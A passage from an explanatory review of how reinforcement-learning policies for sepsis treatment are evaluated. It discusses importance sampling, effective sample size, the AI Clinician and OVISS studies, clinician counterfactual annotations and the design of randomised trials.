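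But this explanation supports much of the critics' point. The method ranked a harmful policy above the doctors because of which patients remained in the calculation, and the problem was not visible in the estimate itself. Readers need to know which patients remained in the AI Clinician's calculation before they can trust the same method there.

The rest of the reply does not answer this, because it concerns the doses the policy recommends. Suppose there are 100 patients, 60 of them stable. Doctors and a learned policy agree that the stable patients need no drugs, and six of them die. For the 40 severe patients, the policy recommends a vasopressor, but their doctors give only fluid, and 16 die. The policy recommends far more vasopressor than the doctors give, but only the stable patients received the treatment it recommends. Its estimated mortality is therefore 10 per cent, compared with 22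 per cent for the doctors. The corresponding values are 80 and 56, close to the published 84.5 and 56.9, although nothing in the example suggests that the vasopressor would help anyone. The similarity does not prove that the real figures arose in this way. In the real records, some severe patients did receive the recommended doses, and their large weights would have partly compensated for the severe patients who did not.

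The similarity between the doctors' treatment and the zero-drug policy is also irrelevant. Every patient matches the doctors' own policy, so the estimate for that policy includes all the severe cases and the deaths among them, however little treatment the doctors gave on average.

The critics also overstated their case. They suggested that the system could learn to "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases. Policy iteration uses only the transition table, not the importance weights, so the system could not have learned this directly. But the developers chose the version with the highest estimated value out of 500, which could favour a version whose hard cases had dropped out of the estimate. The method also does not ignore deaths after recommended treatment, since a death counts in full if the doctor followed the policy throughout.

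Evidence from Jeter and colleagues' own rebuilt model only partly supports each side. The model included only patients who had received both drugs, so never-treated patients could not inflate the score. The learned policy still had an estimated value of about 40, or 30 per cent mortality, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors, whose patients had a mortality of 40 per cent. Patients who never needed treatment therefore cannot fully explain such an advantage. But the same model left a patient with low blood pressure untreated for hours, so a high value did not guarantee sensible doses.

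Komorowski and colleagues wrote that there was no indication that the policy favoured the least sick patients. The short stays of the 25 matching patients in the 2018 study suggest that the patients who remain after matching can be very unusual. A short stay can mean a quick recovery or an early death, so the length alone does not show which way the estimate is biased. The developers would have to report how many patients determined the AI Clinician's value, and how ill those patients were, to settle the matter for that policy.

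### Another version, another policy

Even a reliable estimate would apply only to the version of the policy that the researchers had tested. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the same patients, the resulting policies agreed with their original policy on only 26 per cent of treatments. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports similar sensitivity in a neural-network policy for sepsis. Changing the inputs, the length of the time intervals, the reward or even the random seed could significantly change its recommendations.

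Two policies can recommend mostly different doses and still have the same value, especially if, as Park and colleagues suspect, the doses make little difference to outcomes in these records. An estimate of overall survival might then carry over to a retrained version, but a judgement about particular doses would not. Clinicians in the studies described earlier mostly judged rebuilt or retrained versions of the AI Clinician, or advice that researchers had invented, so their judgements may not apply to the policy whose value the developers published in 2018. A hospital that retrains a policy on its own patients would have to test it again.

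Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value from many versions also tends to inflate that estimate. If 500 policies are equally good and their estimates vary by chance, the highest estimate will be too high. Testing the chosen policy on new patients, as the AI Clinician's developers did with their second database, removes this error. The new estimate can still be confounded, and it still leaves out patients whose treatment did not match the policy.

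Researchers have not settled on the right length of interval either. Sun, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026), found the best and most stable results with intervals of one or two hours in one of two learning setups, but the trend changed in the other. These results also come from off-policy evaluation, so the evaluation itself may cause part of the difference between interval lengths.

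### Random doses against trained policies

An obviously bad policy should score badly on a sound measure. Luo and colleagues applied this test to sepsis treatment by comparing ten policies, including random doses, no drugs and always the largest doses, on nine measures. They repeated the comparison five times for each combination of 13 patient groups and three kinds of reward, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

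One of the rewards subtracts points in every interval according to an early-warning score for vital signs, and one more point if the patient dies. Values are therefore negative, and those closest to zero are best. The doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Always the largest doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
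| Model trained to copy doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Best-scoring learned policy | −3.79 | −0.14 |

Weighted importance sampling gave random doses a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, and almost as high a value as the best learned policy. The doubly robust method rated all ten policies above the doctors and ranked giving everyone the largest doses second. The clearest evidence of a fault is that the doubly robust method rated a policy that imitates doctors four points above the doctors themselves, when the two values should be close.

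The best learned policy also agreed little with the doctors' doses, scoring 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the copying model. Its importance-sampling score must therefore depend on a small number of patients. Luo and colleagues show how the largest weights are distributed and trace them to doses that doctors rarely gave, but they do not report an effective sample size in the main text.

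The zero-drug policy did not beat the doctors with this reward and weighted importance sampling, so the 2018 anomaly does not appear in every analysis. The ranking of the trained policies also changed with the reward. One algorithm won most often with the early-warning reward, and another with a reward based on survival. With a third reward, based on organ failure, copying doctors won more often than any reinforcement-learning method.

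Luo and colleagues remain hopeful about the field. In patients whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, one learned policy scored better than the copying model on nearly every measure, including agreement with doctors' doses. This is more persuasive than a high value alone, because closer agreement leaves more patients in the estimate. They recommend that researchers always include simple policies as a check on the measures. A measure fails this check if it scores random doses above doctors' doses, though passing would not validate it.

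### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent policy for septic shock makes a much simpler decision than the AI Clinician. Each hour, it recommends whether to start vasopressin as a second vasopressor in patients already on norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on 3,608 Californian patients and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

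In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31 per cent of patients, and the policy would have started it in 87 per cent. The policy would also have started it when patients were on less norepinephrine, at a median dose of 0.20 rather than 0.37 µg/kg/min. Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's value at 31 points above the doctors', with a confidence interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals who were held back for testing, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the doctors' treatment might have been better.

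With only two options, doctor and policy agree by chance far more often than with 25. But a policy that starts a drug in almost three times as many patients as doctors do must still differ from practice for most of those patients. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, 338 received it in the recommended hour, which is at most 4 per cent of the 8,884 patients for whom the policy recommended the drug. The policy recommended no vasopressin for the other 1,333. If doctor and policy must agree throughout a patient's treatment to count as a match, at most 1,671 of the 10,217 patients can match, and up to four fifths of these would be patients who received no vasopressin and, according to the policy, did not need it. The same difficulty arose in the zero-drug dispute. The main text gives no effective sample size and does not describe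 the patients who received most of the weight in the estimate.

Besides making this estimate, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared deaths hour by hour according to whether the doctor's decision matched the policy's, adjusting for changes in the patient's condition. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (an odds ratio of 0.81). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse than the doctors. A deliberately crude rule, starting vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock began, showed no benefit. These results count in the study's favour, because not every rule that uses more vasopressin scored well on the measure.

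The finding had other weaknesses. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour intervals or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. A hidden factor could explain the lower mortality if it raised both the odds of following the policy and the odds of survival by about 46 per cent. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may simply be watching their patients more closely.

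The fullest reply was *OVISS* (2025), a critical appraisal by the intensive care review site The Bottom Line. It identified the small overlap as a weakness. When a policy differs so much from doctors' decisions, the few patients whose treatment matches it receive very large weights. The researchers had capped the weights in their hour-by-hour comparison, which makes the estimate more stable but adds bias, so The Bottom Line wanted to know how many weights were capped. The study also did not report how accurately its model of the clinician policy predicted doctors' decisions, and its learning method could recommend actions that no doctor had taken in a given state.

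The Bottom Line questioned the reward as well. It subtracted 20 points for death and added one for each hour survived, so a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44, other things being equal. The Bottom Line still supported testing such a policy on real patients, with a doctor checking its decisions. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor interviewed for CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, also did not conclude that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

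### Two estimators and 94 patients

The more recent *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) reports the overlap openly. It evaluates a learned policy with the same methods, though for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, not for sepsis. The evaluation had 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21 per cent, and the largest weight was about 980 trillion. A common rule of thumb requires an effective sample of at least 10 per cent, here nearly 4,500 patients. By that standard, the 25 matching sepsis patients of 2018 were far too few, as were the 167 who matched the policy closest to ordinary practice.

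The stroke researchers used two estimators and checked whether they agreed. One was a weighted doubly robust method with importance weights capped at 10. The other, fitted Q evaluation, needs no such weights and trains a model to predict the total reward from each state onwards under the policy. The two estimates differed by 0.055 with the ordinary reward, above the limit of 0.02 that the researchers had set, and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding.

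If the two estimates in this check are far apart, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Once a weight of 980 trillion is reduced to 10, the real outcomes correct the doubly robust estimate much less, so it depends mostly on its model's predictions. The other estimator also depends on a model trained on these kinds of records, and if hidden confounding misleads both models in the same way, they can agree on a wrong answer. For doses that doctors hardly ever gave, agreement between models cannot make up for the lack of patient data, which is one reason some researchers have turned to experts' estimates of untried treatments.

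*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) reports the effective sample size and the capping of weights for every policy it tests on its internal data. To check their program, the researchers evaluated their estimate of the clinician policy as if it were a new policy, which made every weight 1 and the effective sample size the full 500. As they point out, this result follows from the arithmetic and does not validate their estimate of what doctors do, which could be badly wrong and still give 500.

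The study's confidence intervals are similarly limited because they leave out the uncertainty from training the models. The researchers resampled the patients 500 times but kept the fitted models fixed. The missing uncertainty could be large, since a new random seed can change most of a policy's recommendations in this field.

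## Combining clinicians' judgements with patient records

When researchers cannot tell from patient records whether a policy is good, they can ask clinicians. In 2018 Gottesman and colleagues recommended that, where statistical evaluation is difficult, experts check whether a policy makes clinical sense and whether its description of the patient leaves out anything important. But when clinicians objected to the AI Clinician a year later, its developers, three of whom had co-written the 2018 advice, answered that doctors' practice is not the gold standard and that survival is what matters.

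Researchers can reasonably turn to clinicians when the estimate from patient records is in doubt, or return to the estimate when clinicians have doubts. But if they can always appeal to the other source, they never have to accept an unfavourable evaluation.

### When two graders are better than one

Suppose that half of all candidate policies are good. A panel of clinicians approves 80 per cent of the good policies and 30 per cent of the bad ones, and an estimate from patient records is equally accurate.

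| Rule for passing a policy | Good policies that pass | Bad policies that pass | Good share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader approves | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Both approve, with independent errors | 64% | 9% | 88% |
| Either approves, with independent errors | 96% | 51% | 65% |
| Both approve, with identical errors | 80% | 30% | 73% |

Requiring both graders to approve a policy removes most of the bad policies if the graders make their mistakes independently. Accepting a policy that either grader approves, as the circle allows, is worse than consulting one grader. If both graders always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing.

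Clinicians' judgements and patient records can be wrong in the same way, because severity of illness can confound both a doctor's experience and the data. Their errors are more independent when the clinician relies on information missing from the outcome data, such as how quickly norepinephrine acts or a note about a tumour. It also helps if clinicians give their judgement before they see the policy's dose or its estimated value.

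### Leaving the choice to the doctor

One way to combine the two is to let the records narrow down the doses and the doctor choose among them. A reward based on survival ignores side effects and patients' wishes, so several doses may look almost equally good. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, therefore trained a set-valued policy, which recommends every dose whose estimated value is close to the best. They chose a margin $\zeta$ and required that in every state

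$$V^{\pi}(s)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the best achievable value, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value if the doctor picks the worst dose in the set now and at every later step. With a margin of 5 per cent and a best value of 60, the value must be at least 57 even under the worst choices. This rule prevents small losses from adding up to more than the margin. A half-litre of fluid might have a value of 59 if the best doses follow, but only 55 if the worst permitted ones do, so the algorithm would leave it out.

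Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 patients from the Boston database. With the 5 per cent margin, half of the states had more than one recommended dose. Allowing this choice lowered the policy's estimated score from 91.6 to 84.3 with one estimator and from 92.2 to 89.7 with another, while the doctors' treatment scored 73.1. The researchers counted 2,801 of the 4,189 test patients as usable. However, they had given doses outside the recommended set a combined probability of 1 per cent, so a patient whose doctor chose such a dose could still count as usable, with a very small weight.

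An intensive care physician who co-wrote the paper helped interpret the sets. Most grouped neighbouring doses, which is plausible. Some, however, grouped very large doses of both fluid and vasopressor with no treatment, as nearly equivalent options. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the outcome was similar either way. Confounding could produce the same pattern, because doctors give the largest doses to the patients most likely to die. A doctor may have good reasons, unavailable to the computer, for choosing between 300 and 400 mL, but a set containing both extremes offers little useful guidance.

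Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, based their dose ranges on uncertainty instead. They resampled the patients 100 times and re-estimated the value of each dose each time. The system rejected a dose if its value was significantly below that of the best dose and otherwise accepted it. It marked doses that doctors had never given in that state as unobserved, so a doctor would know that the records contain no evidence about them.

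The system rejected 69.9 per cent of the decisions doctors had made. This figure probably exaggerates how certain those rejections were, because the test treated 100 re-estimates from the same patients as separate observations, so two doses could count as different even when their estimates overlapped heavily. Resampling also cannot detect confounding, because every new sample contains the same bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a doctor who knows more about the patient may get better results than the system even when the doctor's decision has a lower estimated value.

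Neither study asked doctors to treat patients using these lists. In the randomised experiment with 228 physicians that Sivaraman and colleagues presented in November 2026, participants improved on poor advice more easily when they saw it directly and with fewer options. This gives some reason for caution, although the experiment used a different system.

### The few records on which an estimate depends

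Clinicians can also help to check the estimate itself. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the observations that affect it most. A transition is one step in a patient's record: a state, the treatment given, and the next state. Its influence is the change in the estimated value when the researcher removes it:

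$$I_j=\hat V_{-j}-\hat V$$

For importance sampling, the researcher removes a patient's whole trajectory instead. In the earlier example of three patients, the weighted estimate was 60, but without patient A it would be −100. A's influence is therefore −160, and a clinician should look at A's record before anyone relies on the estimate.

The clinician judges whether a patient in the recorded state, given the recorded treatment, would probably have moved to the next state in the record. If blood pressure apparently doubled after 30 mL of fluid, a clinician might suspect a faulty reading. The researchers can then remove the transition and recalculate, restrict the result to patients whose estimates don't depend on it, or declare the estimate unreliable. They don't need a clinician when an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the dose the policy recommends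 next, because the records then can't be used to evaluate the policy.

Clinicians are better suited to answering a question about one transition than one about survival at 90 days. The transition also comes from a real patient, unlike the roll-outs in trajectory inspection. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues tested the method on a cancer simulator and, with practising clinicians, on intensive care records of patients with acute low blood pressure.

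An estimate can be badly wrong even when no single transition has much influence on it. If doctors gave more fluid to thousands of patients who looked ill in ways the record missed, removing any one of them would barely change the estimate. Experts may also remove a real but surprising recovery because it contradicts their beliefs. If they remove surprising survivors more readily than surprising deaths, the corrected estimate will move towards what they already expected.

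### Filling in a dose nobody gave

Patient records do not show what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking clinicians to estimate this. For example, if a patient received fluid, a clinician estimates what would have happened with a vasopressor. This estimate is called a counterfactual annotation.

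Suppose 100 patients all received fluid first. Of the 50 mild cases, 90 per cent survived, and of the 50 severe cases, 50 per cent did, so overall survival was 70 per cent. A new policy would still give fluid to the mild cases but start a vasopressor immediately in the severe ones. No severe patient received that treatment, so importance sampling has no outcome to use. A clinician reads the severe patients' charts and estimates that 60 per cent would have survived with the vasopressor. The policy's estimated survival is then

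$$0.5\times90+0.5\times60=75\%$$

A researcher might be tempted to add the 50 annotations to the data as 50 extra patients. Two thirds of the patients would then be severe, and the estimate would fall to 70 per cent, hiding the policy's benefit. Tang and Wiens avoid this by making each patient's real outcome and annotations share a total weight of one. If every untried dose has an annotation and all doses get equal weight, the estimate for one patient is

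$$\hat v=\pi_L(s,a)\,r+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a}\pi_L(s,\tilde a)\,g^{\tilde a}$$

where $r$ is the real outcome after the dose $a$ that the patient received, and $g^{\tilde a}$ is the expert's estimate for another dose $\tilde a$. In the example, the new policy never gives fluid first to severe patients, so their real outcomes get no weight. The estimate for half of the patients is therefore entirely the clinician's opinion.

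Suppose a clinician estimates that 80 per cent of the severe cases would survive with early vasopressors, when the true figure is 60 per cent. The policy's estimated survival rises to 85 per cent, and its apparent advantage over the doctors grows from 5 to 15 percentage points. A clinician who distrusts early vasopressors and says 40 per cent would lower the policy's estimated survival to 65 per cent, making a helpful policy look harmful. The records contain no data that could correct either clinician's estimate.

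### Predicting the rest of the treatment

Annotation is harder when patients receive repeated doses. Ideally, the clinician would estimate the patient's expected outcome if the untried dose came next and the new policy chose every later dose. Tang and Wiens concede that clinicians may find this impossible. A clinician is more likely to imagine ordinary care afterwards, which biases the estimate if the policy would treat the patient differently. Tang and Wiens propose correcting this bias with a model of how patients respond, built from the records. This reintroduces the confounding in the records that the clinician's judgement was meant to help overcome.

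They tested these variants on a sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients each. Because the simulator's rules were known, they could compare every estimate with the true value, on a scale from minus 1 to 1.

| Method | Typical error | Agreement with the true ranking of policies (1 is perfect) | Correct verdicts on whether a policy beats current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
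| Ideal annotations, added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Ideal annotations, properly weighted | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Annotations that assume usual care | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same annotations after correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Even annotations that assumed usual care gave much better results than none, but with them the method still misclassified 22 per cent of the policies that were worse than current practice as at least as good. The effective sample size rose from 77 without annotations to 994 with either ideal annotations or ones that assumed usual care. Once annotations are added, a large effective sample size therefore does not mean that the estimate rests on many real outcomes.

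These annotations all came from the simulator, not from clinicians. Tang and Wiens wanted to understand the method before asking for doctors' time. Annotating all 24 untried actions at each of 13 intervals for 1,000 patients would take 312,000 judgements, or 5,200 hours at one minute each. They suggest collecting some of the judgements and training a model to fill in the rest.

Clinicians could make these judgements without seeing the policy, which would reduce the risk that its recommendations influence them. However, the ideal version of the method requires them to predict the outcome of following the policy for the rest of a stay, which they cannot do without knowing the policy.

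### Correcting the expert with real outcomes

In *CANDOR* (2024), Mandyam, Tang and colleagues combine annotations with a doubly robust estimate. They tried three ways of doing so and preferred using the annotations only to train a model that predicts outcomes, then correcting its predictions with real patients:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_i\left[\hat R^{+}(s_i,\pi_L)+\frac{\pi_L(s_i,a_i)}{\pi_C(s_i,a_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat R^{+}(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

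The first term is the model's predicted outcome under the learned policy. The second adds the weighted difference between real patients' outcomes and the model's predictions for them.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 severe patients did receive an early vasopressor, and six survived. The model uses the optimistic clinician's estimate of 80 per cent. Each of the 10 patients has a weight of 5, and their survival rate is 20 points below the prediction. The correction therefore removes the clinician's error by lowering the estimate for severe patients from 80 to 60 per cent.

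This protection works only if some patients received the dose. Without the 10 patients, there would be no correction and the estimate would stay at 80. If only two had received it and both survived, the correction would raise the estimate to 100. The method removes the expert's bias on average over many repetitions, but a single result can depend on a handful of patients. The proof also assumes that researchers know how often doctors choose each dose in each state, but for sepsis they have to estimate this from patient records.

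*CANDOR* covers only single decisions. In a sepsis simulator reduced to one step, its preferred method performed well even when the annotations were biased. To test the method on real records, the researchers used data on potassium infusions and had OpenAI's o1, a language model, predict what patients' potassium levels would have been after other doses. With 100 of these annotations, the preferred method had the smallest error of the methods compared.

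*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to five language models and to sodium as well as potassium. The models' predictions improved the estimates in most cases, though beyond a certain point more annotations added little. The researchers chose these treatments because they have established guidelines and fairly predictable effects. A blood test within hours shows whether a prediction about potassium was right. The effect of a fluid dose on survival at 90 days is far less predictable, and no later test can show what a different dose would have done.

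Tan and colleagues used a language model to score sepsis stays that had already ended, so it did not have to predict the result of an untried dose.

### What to do when annotators disagree

These methods treat disagreement between annotators mainly as random noise. In Tang and Wiens's simulations, even large random errors did little harm because they partly cancelled out. Real clinicians, however, may disagree because they hold different theories of treatment. If half of a panel believes in early vasopressors and half in more fluid, their average judgement is a compromise that may not be close to the truth. If the whole panel shares one mistaken theory, their judgements will agree closely and look precise despite being wrong.

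*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) assigns each source of annotations its own bias, random error and cost, then uses an algorithm to decide which annotations to buy. Two sources with opposite biases can be worth combining. For example, if one overestimates survival by 10 points and the other underestimates it by 10, their average is correct.

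They also calculate when biased annotations improve an estimator of the *CANDOR* type. Their simplified calculation covers a single dose and assumes that annotations vary as much as real outcomes. For the 10 severe patients who received an early vasopressor, 60 per cent of whom survived, adding one annotation helps unless its source is biased by more than about 46 percentage points, because the 10 real outcomes dilute it. An unlimited number of annotations from the same source helps only if the bias is below about 14 points, because hundreds of annotations with the same bias can outweigh the real outcomes.

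To use these rules, researchers must know each source's bias, which they can measure only on cases with a known answer. Xiang and colleagues worked with invented clinical sources and with language models that predicted students' response times, and left human annotators to future work. Researchers have no known answer for a fluid dose that no similar patient received, so they cannot measure a clinician's bias in judging that dose.

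### Auditing a policy against the guideline

Ren and Liao presented *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* at the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium on 8 November 2026. They use "toxic mimicry" to describe a policy copying harmful patterns from patient records, such as the withdrawal of treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. They argue that standard measures cannot detect this because those measures only assess how well a policy imitates doctors. This claim is too strong for fitted Q evaluation, one of the two measures they name, because it estimates a policy's value. However, a confounded estimate of value can also miss the problem.

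In their "counterfactual clinical audit", the researcher changes one of the patient measurements given to the policy, rather than the dose, and checks whether the recommendation changes in the direction that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines imply. They audited two policies trained on the Boston records. As lactate rose, a sign that the patient was getting worse, the Medical Decision Transformer recommended less vasopressor. The other policy, whose training included safeguards against confounding, responded in line with physiology.

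The audit does not require predicting survival, and researchers can repeat it for thousands of patients without a panel of clinicians. It revealed a fault that fits the earlier concern about patients whose families had stopped treatment. However, giving less vasopressor when lactate is high is not always wrong, since the patient may need fluid instead. A policy could also pass the audit by moving every dose in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Because the guideline comes from experts and trials, auditing a policy against it cannot settle questions that it leaves to doctors' judgement.

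### What a trial could settle

Liu and colleagues call a randomised trial the gold standard for any treatment guideline. Randomly choosing which patients' doctors receive a policy's advice makes the two groups equally ill on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Researchers can then compare deaths directly, without weights, a model of doctors' decisions, or an expert's guess about an untried dose. Methods that combine clinicians' judgements with patient records can make an estimate more credible, but each still depends on the records being free of hidden confounding or on experts being right about outcomes they never saw.

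The AI Clinician's published estimates implied a fall in deaths from about 22 to 8 per cent, if the discount is ignored. A trial with about 100 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. If doctors followed the advice only enough to get half the benefit, the trial would need about 480 patients per group. Detecting a more believable reduction of three percentage points would take about 2,800 per group, making the trial several times the size of ARISE FLUIDS.

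Doctors must trust a policy to some degree before such a trial can start, because there is no equipoise if the policy has obvious hazards. They must also follow some of its advice during the trial. If they reject all of it, or if the policy recommends only what they would have done anyway, both groups receive the same treatment and the trial can't test the policy's doses. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) argues more generally that advice must be similar enough to doctors' decisions to seem safe and different enough to improve care.

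Their pilot study shows how researchers might check for this minimum of trust. Three intensive care consultants read the data of 10 patients and entered the doses they would choose, each with a range of uncertainty. The researchers then counted how many consultants' ranges included a given dose. This count preserves disagreement that an average would hide, and a dose can pass even if it is nobody's first choice.

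| Source of the dose | Average share of consultants whose range included the vasopressor dose | Vasopressor doses outside all three ranges | Fluid doses outside all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctors | 70% | 3% | 13% |
| AI Clinician's model | 47% | 23% | 10% |
| New policy | 64% | 3% | 3% |

The study is far too small to rank the policies, but nearly a quarter of the older model's vasopressor doses fell outside all three consultants' ranges. Someone would have to check such doses for a specific danger before a trial. Being unusual should not be enough to rule a dose out, because the treating doctors' own fluid doses fell outside all three ranges 13 per cent of the time.

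Experts therefore need to agree only that the policy is safe enough to test. Requiring them to believe that it is better than their own treatment would make the reasoning circular again, because the trial is meant to find out whether it is better.

Doctors in the trial would have to be free to refuse a dose they considered dangerous. The investigators should record each refusal but keep the patient in the randomly assigned group. Doctors would probably refuse more often for the sickest patients, so excluding patients whose doctors refused a dose would reintroduce the confounding that randomisation removed.
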